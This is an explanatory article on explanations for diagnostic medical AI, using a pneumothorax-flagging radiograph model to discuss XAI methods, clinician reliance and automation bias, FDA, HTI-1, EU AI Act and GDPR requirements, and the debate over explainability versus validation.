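# Explanations in medical AI under human oversight: what the rules require, how to audit an explanation, and how clinicians use it

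## Diagnostic models, their explanations and the clinician who checks them

Diagnostic AI models estimate, from a medical image or a patient's record, how likely it is that a disease is present. A clinician usually makes the decision and can accept the model's advice or overrule it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement at Copenhagen's emergency line. Software analyses each call and displays an alert when it detects a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and can then disregard the alert.

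Oversight of this kind depends on the clinician being able to tell good advice from bad, which is hard with these models. A typical image model is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a diagnosis by reading them. Explanations are supposed to supply that reason. An explanation is anything the software displays with its output to account for it, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a weight for each of the patient's blood values, or a paragraph of text. The research field that produces explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI, and legal duties of human oversight have given hospitals a further reason to take an interest in it.

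### From radiograph to flag

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. One possible cause is a pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or wholly collapses. The condition can be life-threatening, and a chest radiograph is the usual first test. The department's software gives the radiograph a score of 0.82 for pneumothorax, which is above its threshold of 0.50, so a flag appears beside the image. On the radiograph, the doctor sees a faint line running down the upper right side of the chest, which might be the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin.

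CheXNet, a chest radiograph model that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) presented in *CheXNet*, is old but shows how such a score is computed. The model shrinks the radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 121 layers. Most of these layers slide small filters over the output of earlier layers to produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Early feature maps respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger structures. The last layer gives each feature map a weight and adds the results into a single number, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.50, and the patient's 0.82 corresponds to a z of about 1.5.

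Training sets the model's weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, labelled for up to 14 findings, including pneumothorax. For each image, the training procedure compares the score p with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which in its basic form is −log p if the disease is labelled present and −log(1 − p) if it is labelled absent. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the image the score should depend on, so the model can learn to use any pattern that correlates with the label. The examples of CheXNet's successes include a patient with a pneumothorax who already has a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that had only learned to recognise drains would also have got that image right.

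The score looks like a probability, but reading 0.82 as "82 in 100" is safe only if someone has checked that about 82 of every 100 radiographs with that score show a pneumothorax.

People choose the model's threshold. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* compares one developer's pneumothorax threshold of 0.208 with alternatives of 0.191 for inpatients and 0.079 for outpatients. A radiograph scoring 0.15 would raise a flag only at the outpatient threshold, although the network's computation is the same each time. Lowering a threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. The decision margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, which is 0.32 for the emergency patient.

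A flag on a patient without the disease is a false positive. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists common causes: rib edges, the border of the heart, air pockets within the lung, gas in the stomach, tubes and skin folds. In a missed finding, the disease is present but the score stays under the threshold. Missed lung collapses are typically small, as in the radiographs of patients lying flat in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. If the software draws an explanation only when it raises a flag, a missed finding comes with no explanation.

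Even a good model raises many false flags when a disease is rare. Pneumothorax was present in 21 of the 940 patients in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, or about 22 in 1,000. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 radiographs, it would raise about 20 correct flags and 49 false ones. A doctor therefore has good reason to doubt a flag from such a model, and the software offers an explanation to help the doctor decide whether the flag is correct.

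### What the software could show

Much of the XAI work in medical imaging concerns heatmaps, or saliency maps, which are overlays that mark the regions said to have influenced the output. For the emergency patient, the heatmap might be a red patch over the upper right lung. The standard method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). For each feature map in the last convolutional layer, it calculates how much the pneumothorax score would change if each value in the map rose slightly, and averages those changes to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to fit over the image.

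This method has two limits. Setting negative values to zero removes whatever counted against a pneumothorax. The grid is also coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues give as examples, so on a film 35 centimetres wide each cell is 2.5 centimetres across, much wider than the hairline that worries the doctor.

Feature scores assign each input a share of the prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, estimates them by altering the input. It divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's score for each altered version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more importance to versions closer to the original, and uses each patch's weight as its feature score. The doctor would see the handful of patches that raised the model's score. LIME can't identify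 causes that patches can't represent. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch explains why. LIME would also fail to show that a radiograph model was responding to the overall greyness of films from a portable machine.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the model's average output when it has no information about the patient. It then adds the inputs one at a time and measures how far each moves the score. An input's share is the average of that change over every possible order. Suppose the department's model also took in oxygen saturation and had a base value of 0.10. The image alone would bring the score to 0.60, the oxygen reading alone to 0.16, and both together to 0.82. The image adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.66 if it comes second, so its share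 is 0.58. Oxygen saturation adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.22 if it comes second, so its share is 0.14. The base value and the shares add up to exactly 0.82, and Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of shares has this property along with two other reasonable ones. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so programs estimate the shares, often by treating the inputs as independent of one another, even though a collapsed lung and a low oxygen reading are clearly related.

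A display of similar past cases would show two or three earlier radiographs, with their confirmed diagnoses, beside the new one. The simplest way to find them is to search for images whose feature maps resemble the new image's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) lists another method, influence functions, which estimate how the prediction would have changed if a given image had been left out of training. The two methods can pick different images, because an image that closely resembles the new one may have had little effect on the model's weights.

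A counterfactual is an altered input that would have led to a different output. For the emergency patient, it could be the same radiograph with the faint line erased, which would score below 0.50. Software searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Amann and colleagues note that counterfactuals are easy to follow because people often explain things by contrast too, but that finding meaningful ones can be difficult and take a lot of computation. Scattered pixel changes that no human chest could produce may also flip the prediction.

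Systems built on language models can also give their reasons in prose, for example that a lung edge is visible with no lung markings beyond it. The model generates this text one word or word fragment at a time, selecting each for how well it continues the preceding text. The reasoning may come before or after the answer. In some systems, a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, supplies the reasons for another model's prediction. In others, a search component fetches passages from guidelines or earlier reports, and the text cites them. The doctor can check that a cited passage supports the sentence, but this does not show whether the passage affected the score.

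Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning they are added to a model that works without them. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. Amann and colleagues give regression formulas and decision trees as examples, but note that a tree with enough branches is no longer readable either. For images, one option is a concept bottleneck, a network that first estimates named signs (a visible lung edge, missing lung markings) and then computes the pneumothorax score from those alone. People can inspect how the model gets from the signs to the score, but the step from pixels to "visible lung edge" is as opaque as before. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that a model's makers still have to prove, by the same tests as any post hoc method.

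### What the clinician does with the advice

The flag on the emergency patient is right or wrong, and the doctor follows it or rejects it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has a name for each of the four outcomes:

| | The doctor follows the flag | The doctor rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The lung has collapsed | Correct adherence: treatment starts | Detrimental override: the patient goes untreated |
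| The line is a skin fold | Detrimental adherence: the patient risks a needless chest drain | Corrective override: the doctor catches the error |

Detrimental adherence is also called over-reliance, and detrimental override under-reliance. The same four outcomes are possible when the software raises no flag. In that case, a clinician would be over-relying on the model if they sent home a patient whose small pneumothorax it missed. Over-reliance often results from automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

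*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites a common definition on which reliance is appropriate when people agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. A high rate of agreement does not establish appropriate reliance, because a doctor who accepts every flag from a very accurate model will nearly always be right but will catch none of its errors. Even when a doctor follows a correct flag, the flag may have made no difference, because the doctor may have already seen the collapsed lung. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore also considers whether the person's own first judgement was right, which gives eight combinations. Several measures of reliance start from that first judgement.

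Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) criticise the field for confusing the two. They cite one experiment that measured trust by how often people went along with the machine and another that measured it with a survey scale. A person's trust and reliance can easily differ. A doctor may rate the software highly and still overrule this flag because the line continues past the edge of the chest, as skin folds can. A colleague who distrusts the software may accept the flag at four in the morning with eleven patients waiting. According to Scharowski and colleagues, workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task all affect reliance, regardless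 of how much a person trusts the system.

Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trust in a model from trust in a single prediction. Test results on thousands of past patients can justify trust in the model. The doctor looking at the faint line needs calibrated trust in a single prediction, meaning trust that rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right about this patient.

### True of the model, or convincing to the doctor

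Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. These are easy to confuse. A red patch over the upper right lung is plausible because a radiologist would look there, but it is faithful only if that region changed the model's score. The doctor cannot check this by looking at the patch, because that requires knowing how the model worked, and a doctor who knew that would not need the explanation. Written explanations are even more tempting to trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations behind the answer. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least when someone makes a consequential decision believing it shows the model's reasoning.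 They also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever exist, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works, yet users would do better with them, because highlighted punctuation reveals an error. For the emergency patient, suppose instead that the heatmap is entirely faithful and the score came from the upper right lung. A collapsed lung would produce a patch there, but so would a fold of skin that the model mistook for one. The heatmap shows the doctor where the model's evidence lay but doesn't help them decide whether to put in a drain.

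An explanation may thus misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one may not help the clinician decide. Testing is needed to establish whether a particular explanation lets a clinician catch a particular model's mistakes, however convincing the picture looks.

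## Finding out what the law requires of an explanation

Whether anyone has to explain the emergency patient's pneumothorax flag depends first on how the law classifies the software. In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from medical device regulation because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption, but it imposes duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers.

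### Which software is a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps clinicians diagnose disease. In December 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, decision support is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

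1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
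4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The pneumothorax software fails the first condition because it analyses a radiograph. No explanation can change that, since the condition concerns what goes into the software. The software would still be a device if the manufacturer replaced the neural network with a formula that could be worked through by hand and printed every step beside the image. FDA also counts enhancing an image or measuring a structure in it as analysis, and it treats software that offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses from an image as a device too.

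Two tools with the same output can therefore have a different legal status. Software that drafts a report with a diagnostic recommendation may be exempt from regulation if it uses a radiologist's written findings, but it is a device if it works out those findings from the image. A similar rule applies to vital signs. One oxygen reading from a clinic visit is medical information, but hourly readings form a "pattern", and software that analyzes them is not exempt.

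### The chance to review a recommendation

The fourth condition is the closest thing in US device law to a requirement for an explanation, but a product has to meet it only to avoid device regulation. A developer who can't meet it must take the product through that regulation, but doesn't have to produce a better explanation.

To meet the condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended purpose, users and patients, and the inputs the software needs. It should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. This information would be the same for every patient, but the output itself should add details about the individual, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

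FDA's examples show what the individual part might look like. One tool lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines, and indicates whether anything expected was missing from the record. Another suggests follow-up for chronic lung disease from the patient's age and daily step count. It shows the step count beside those of similar patients and flags days without data. A doctor can check the kidney tool's match against the guideline, but has much less to check in a neural network's score, which isn't based on a guideline.

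FDA doesn't exclude neural networks on that ground. The guidance mentions AI among the methods a developer might summarise, and FDA asks for the same background information however complex or secret the software is. The guidance never works through how an AI product could qualify, but the law firm Covington goes slightly too far in calling it silent on AI. At a public briefing in March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a tool built on a large language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

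What counts as sufficient is still unsettled. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to check whether they meet the condition. When the moderator asked what sort of test would be enough, Deoras replied that FDA has no specific recommendations, although it may request test results if it doubts a product's status. The guidance's recommendations are non-binding, and developers can use another approach that achieves the same end. They don't include providing evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, so text that cites a genuine guideline could pass even if the guideline didn't affect the answer.

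### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The four statutory conditions stayed the same, but FDA changed how it applies two of them.

FDA has changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions. Under the earlier position, described in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), such software failed the third condition because it was more likely to replace the professional's judgment than to support it. Critics objected that the statute mentions no such limit. FDA has now moved the limit to the fourth condition, reasoning that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Even a good explanation therefore doesn't meet the condition if the professional has no time to read it.

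Under this approach, an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it works only from the written record. A tool that recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury is also a device, but FDA does not intend to regulate a similar tool for chronic back pain. Under the guidance, FDA also regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. At the March briefing, Deoras added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may still go unregulated, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Covington points out that FDA has never defined "time-critical" and has not changed its overall approach to such software.

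FDA links the limit to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from another law firm, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 aeronautics article. One article is weak support, but the limit doesn't depend entirely on it, because a doctor with thirty seconds can't review much information however strong the bias is.

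The other change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA expected a list of options, which forced developers to invent alternatives where only one course made sense. A single specific output still fails the third condition, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The same policy covers a single risk score. Cooley calls such software non-device decision support, which goes further than the guidance does. FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements, and it can revise that choice more easily than Congress can revise a statute. Covington adds that developers have no definition of "clinically appropriate."

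This leniency makes the explanation more important, because a clinician who sees a single recommendation instead of three ranked options has no listed alternatives to compare it with and can judge it only by its stated basis.

### What FDA asks of a device

Once software counts as a device, its manufacturer usually has to show FDA that it is safe and effective, and the explanation is one part of a larger submission. FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have jointly issued transparency principles, which Britain's MHRA published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) and FDA as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA version defines transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device to the people concerned. It defines "logic" as information about how the device reached an output,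 and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

Under the principles, it is valuable to provide a model's logic when it is "available and easily understood". The logic of a 121-layer network may be neither, in which case the manufacturer can leave it out. Other items apply to opaque models too: known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals for the outputs, and patient groups that the training data represent poorly. A note that the pneumothorax model often mistakes skin folds for a lung edge would count as transparency, and it might help the emergency doctor more than a heatmap. The audience for this information includes patients, administrators and those who pay for care, as well as the clinicians who use the device.

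FDA gives more detailed advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell an AI device. The draft is on FDA's "B-list" of guidances it plans to finalise, and is not for implementation until then. Under the draft, manufacturers should describe settings that let users switch displays such as heatmaps on or off, and how those settings could affect users' decisions.

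For imaging software that assists a clinician, FDA says the main evidence typically comes from a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. This is a demanding test of whether the product as a whole helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanation. If radiologists find more collapsed lungs with a score and a heatmap than with neither, the heatmap may have contributed nothing. The draft also recommends checking that users correctly understand and apply the information they receive, but this does not test whether the explanation is faithful.

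### Disclosure inside electronic records

Many predictive tools run inside electronic record systems. A separate federal rule, the US health department's HTI-1, took effect in February 2024 and covers record systems that hold federal certification. Mindbowser's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Regulations*, a software vendor's guide, notes that a tool exempt from device regulation can still come under HTI-1 when it runs inside a certified system.

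HTI-1 requires a certified system to give users access to 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool that the system's developer supplies. They include the tool's purpose, its input features, uses to avoid, how its makers checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in validation. People often compare this list to a nutrition label or call it a model card. A doctor can learn from it that a sepsis model uses white cell counts, but not whether a patient's white cell count triggered a particular alert.

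In December 2025, the same department proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a wider deregulatory package called HTI-5. The HTI-1 duties continue unless a final rule removes them. If that happens, a hospital could still ask for the same facts in its purchasing contract.

### What European law asks of manufacturers

The EU regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. Article 6 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs such an outside assessment under device law. The pneumothorax software is therefore high-risk.

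Article 13 requires the manufacturer (the "provider" in the Act) to make the system "sufficiently transparent" for the hospital (the "deployer") to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

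The text supports both a narrow and a broad reading of this requirement. On the narrow reading, a doctor can interpret a score of 0.82 if the instructions give the threshold and report how many patients with such scores had a pneumothorax. The provider would then owe no explanation of the individual case. The broad reading is based on the article's purpose, since it is hard to say that doctors can use the output appropriately if they cannot tell a sound flag from an unsound one. The words "where applicable" favour the narrow reading.

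Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks and setting. In particular, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
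- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system

A heatmap would be one of those interpretation tools, although the Act mentions them only as an example. On automation bias, the Act requires the provider only to enable awareness, which a paragraph in the manual or a slide in a training course could arguably do. A clinician can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong flag at the end of a long shift. The word "effectively" in the same article is a better basis for demanding evidence, since oversight that never catches an error is not effective. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that a clinician must catch and no method for counting them. It leaves technical detail to European standards, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply.

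### What hospitals and patients can expect

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior emergency doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject a flag lacks that authority. Hospitals must also monitor the system in use and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 does not require them to produce their own explanations.

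Patients gain less from the Act than clinicians do. Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are instead high-risk through the product laws in Annex I. The software's status as a medical device therefore does not by itself give the patient with the suspected pneumothorax an Article 86 right to an explanation. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also limited to Annex III systems.

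Annex III does include some healthcare software, such as systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare services, classify emergency calls, or triage emergency patients. The cardiac arrest software on Copenhagen's emergency line could plausibly count as classifying calls. The emergency department's pneumothorax score might come within the triage entry if the department used it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A hospital therefore has to look at what it uses the software for, not only at the certificate that came with it.

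Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It refers to Article 22, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had produced its result.

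The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that some medical software offers. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

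The words "actually applied" bring this ruling closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act. A plausible explanation of a different procedure would not satisfy the ruling. But it will seldom help a patient whose doctor makes the decision, because the processing is then not solely automated. In the earlier SCHUFA case (2023), however, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision because a lender drew strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about a department whose doctors accept nearly every flag, but it is uncertain whether a court would extend the reasoning from lenders to doctors.

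### When the European duties begin

The GDPR already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to begin. They were due to reach medical devices on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a hospital may keep using older software that Articles 13 and 14 never cover.

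A separate proposal could remove most of these duties for devices before they start. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. For other products in that section, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. The proposal would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

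Manufacturers favour the move because device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. They argue that a second set of requirements adds paperwork and, with too few notified bodies to do the work, makes patients wait longer for useful products. Patient groups worry about losing protections written for AI. Their concern has some basis when it comes to explanations, because the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error but has no article on interpreting an AI system's output or on automation bias. New rules under device law could restore the substance of Articles 13 and 14. Article 26 is harder to replace, because it binds hospitals and device law mainly binds manufacturers.

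The table summarises the law on explanations for a diagnostic tool such as the pneumothorax software and includes related rules for other kinds of tool.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must explain, and to whom | Measurable standard for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption, fourth condition | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | The basis of each recommendation, to the health professional | None; FDA may ask about usability tests |
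| US, Canadian and British transparency principles | Device manufacturers, as good practice | The device's purpose, performance and limits, and its logic if available and easily understood, to users, patients and others | None |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Device manufacturers, once final and then as advice | How the device works and how settings such as heatmaps may affect decisions, to FDA | Reader studies and usability tests, which judge the device as a whole |
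| HTI-1 | Developers of certified record systems | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, to the system's users | Performance figures for the model, none for an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers, from August 2028 for devices | How to interpret and use the output, to the hospital | None in the Act |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, from August 2028 for devices | Limits, automation bias and correct interpretation, to the person overseeing the system | "Effective" oversight, with no figure attached |
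| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals, from August 2028 for devices | No explanation of individual outputs; hospitals must provide competent, trained overseers | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of systems in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, to the person affected | "Clear and meaningful", with no test |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever controls the data, for solely automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied, to the person concerned | Must be intelligible and describe the real procedure, with no set test |

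## Deciding what an explanation is for and whether one is needed

The law rarely states how good an explanation must be, so a hospital that buys the pneumothorax software has to decide what the heatmap is for and whether it needs one. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) analysed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations from clinical AI, and found no consensus and no shift towards either side over the six years the publications span.

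### The case for requiring explanations

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that leaving explanations out threatens core values of medical ethics. Part of their argument is that someone responsible for a decision should be able to judge the advice behind it, and that nobody can do so without knowing the advice's basis. The emergency doctor, for example, is responsible for the decision to put in a chest drain.

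That last premise is doubtful. Doctors act on laboratory results every day, even though, as Amann and colleagues acknowledge, they know how such a test works in general but can't explain any individual result. Amann and colleagues reply that AI differs because software can often explain a single prediction, but the availability of an explanation doesn't show that a doctor needs it. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can appraise an opaque model by how its makers built and tested it, for example by comparing the patient's details with those of the patients in the training data. They also complain that many defenders of explanations write as if the clinician had only the model's output. The emergency doctor can also look at the radiograph and examine the patient.

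Amann and colleagues also argue that explanations could help when the software and the doctor disagree. If the software flags a pneumothorax and the doctor sees a skin fold, an explanation might show which is wrong by letting the doctor check whether the factors behind the output make clinical sense. Amann and colleagues expect this to work mostly for systematic errors, such as those on types of patient missing from the training data, and much less for random ones. They also accept that doctors rarely have time to analyse a disagreement in depth. Their argument therefore supports explanations only for errors that clinicians can recognise from them in the time they have, and only an experiment can show how many errors that is.

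A patient who consents to a treatment is also entitled to know why the doctor recommends it, and a doctor who relied on an opaque score can't fully explain why. Amann and colleagues imagine a model built to maximise survival being used to recommend treatment for a patient who cares more about relief from suffering. The patient needs to know about that mismatch, but one sentence in the manual about the model's goal would reveal it. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* sets a higher standard, under which physicians should be able to reconstruct the factors that were crucial to the output.

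Blackman and Veerapen disagree, comparing opaque AI with the diagnosis of diseases that have no known cause, which doctors already discuss with patients. The emergency patient can give informed consent to a drain if the doctor explains that air has collapsed the lung, what the drain does and what could go wrong. The software's reasoning matters to the patient mainly if the doctor's confidence in the diagnosis depends on it.

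Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, restate the case for explanations in terms of clinicians' trust, which they think needs a justification that high accuracy alone doesn't supply. But they warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence, so their argument doesn't support an untested heatmap.

### The case for validation instead

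Critics such as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) would rather rely on validation, which means testing the finished model on patients whose data weren't used to train it. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) reports their view that explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single prediction. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) similarly worry that explanations lead people to believe falsely that they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding" in a passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

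This argument assumes that clinicians can't tell a sound explanation from an unsound one, and that seeing an explanation makes them more confident anyway. Cinà and colleagues accept the danger but say it applies mostly to certain kinds of data, such as images. A heatmap may highlight a kidney even though the model responded to something else in the same area. In a patient's record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that is reasonable. This is a fair limit on the criticism, which still applies to the pneumothorax heatmap. A prediction can also be wrong even when the inputs listed for it look reasonable.

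The philosopher Alex London, whom Blackman and Veerapen describe as a figurehead of this side, argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments without such explanations. They prescribe lithium for mood disorders because they have evidence that it works, though they don't fully understand how. If an AI model is like a drug in this respect, evidence of its accuracy should be enough. London adds that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk.

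Blackman and Veerapen collect several objections to the comparison with drugs. One is that researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many retinal photographs ungradable by a model that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during development. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its data, and that an explained model can also fail to generalise. They are right about the Thai hospital, where a local test would expose the problem and a heatmap would add little. Their answer is less convincing when a model relies on a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, because a local test may not reveal it.

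High accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients either. In their 2022 study of Copenhagen's emergency line, Amann and colleagues recount that the software alone detected cardiac arrests faster and with higher sensitivity than the dispatchers. Yet a randomised trial found no significant difference in sensitivity between dispatchers with and without its help. Dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, perhaps because there were many false alarms and no explanations. The trial didn't test whether an explanation would have helped, but it does show that validation has to cover the clinician and the software together.

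In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Marzyeh Ghassemi, take the criticism further. They argue that a simpler model offered as an explanation of an opaque one must differ from it, since a perfect copy would make the original readable and the explanation unnecessary. They conclude that such explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and would have experts check the system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead. Their argument rules out perfect faithfulness, but an approximation can be close enough for a particular use. Verification may also be impractical for the emergency patient, since it might require a CT scan and the doctor may have to act before one can be done.

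Many defenders of explanations want them in addition to validation. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between the two a false dichotomy, and *Explainable AI* (2024) treats both as crucial. A hospital still has to decide how much of its safety argument rests on each.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high, and argues that developers should instead build models that people can read. According to a 2020 summary by Amann and colleagues, she attributes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability to poor modelling. Cinà and colleagues give an example that supports her view, a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

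A well-known pneumonia model shows why readability is useful. The model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in its training data was real, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have put them in serious danger. In a readable model, developers can see the favourable weight for asthma and change it before anyone uses the model. A defender of validation can reply that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would lie in using it to decide whom to send home. Someone would still have to notice that mistake, which is easier when the weight is visible.

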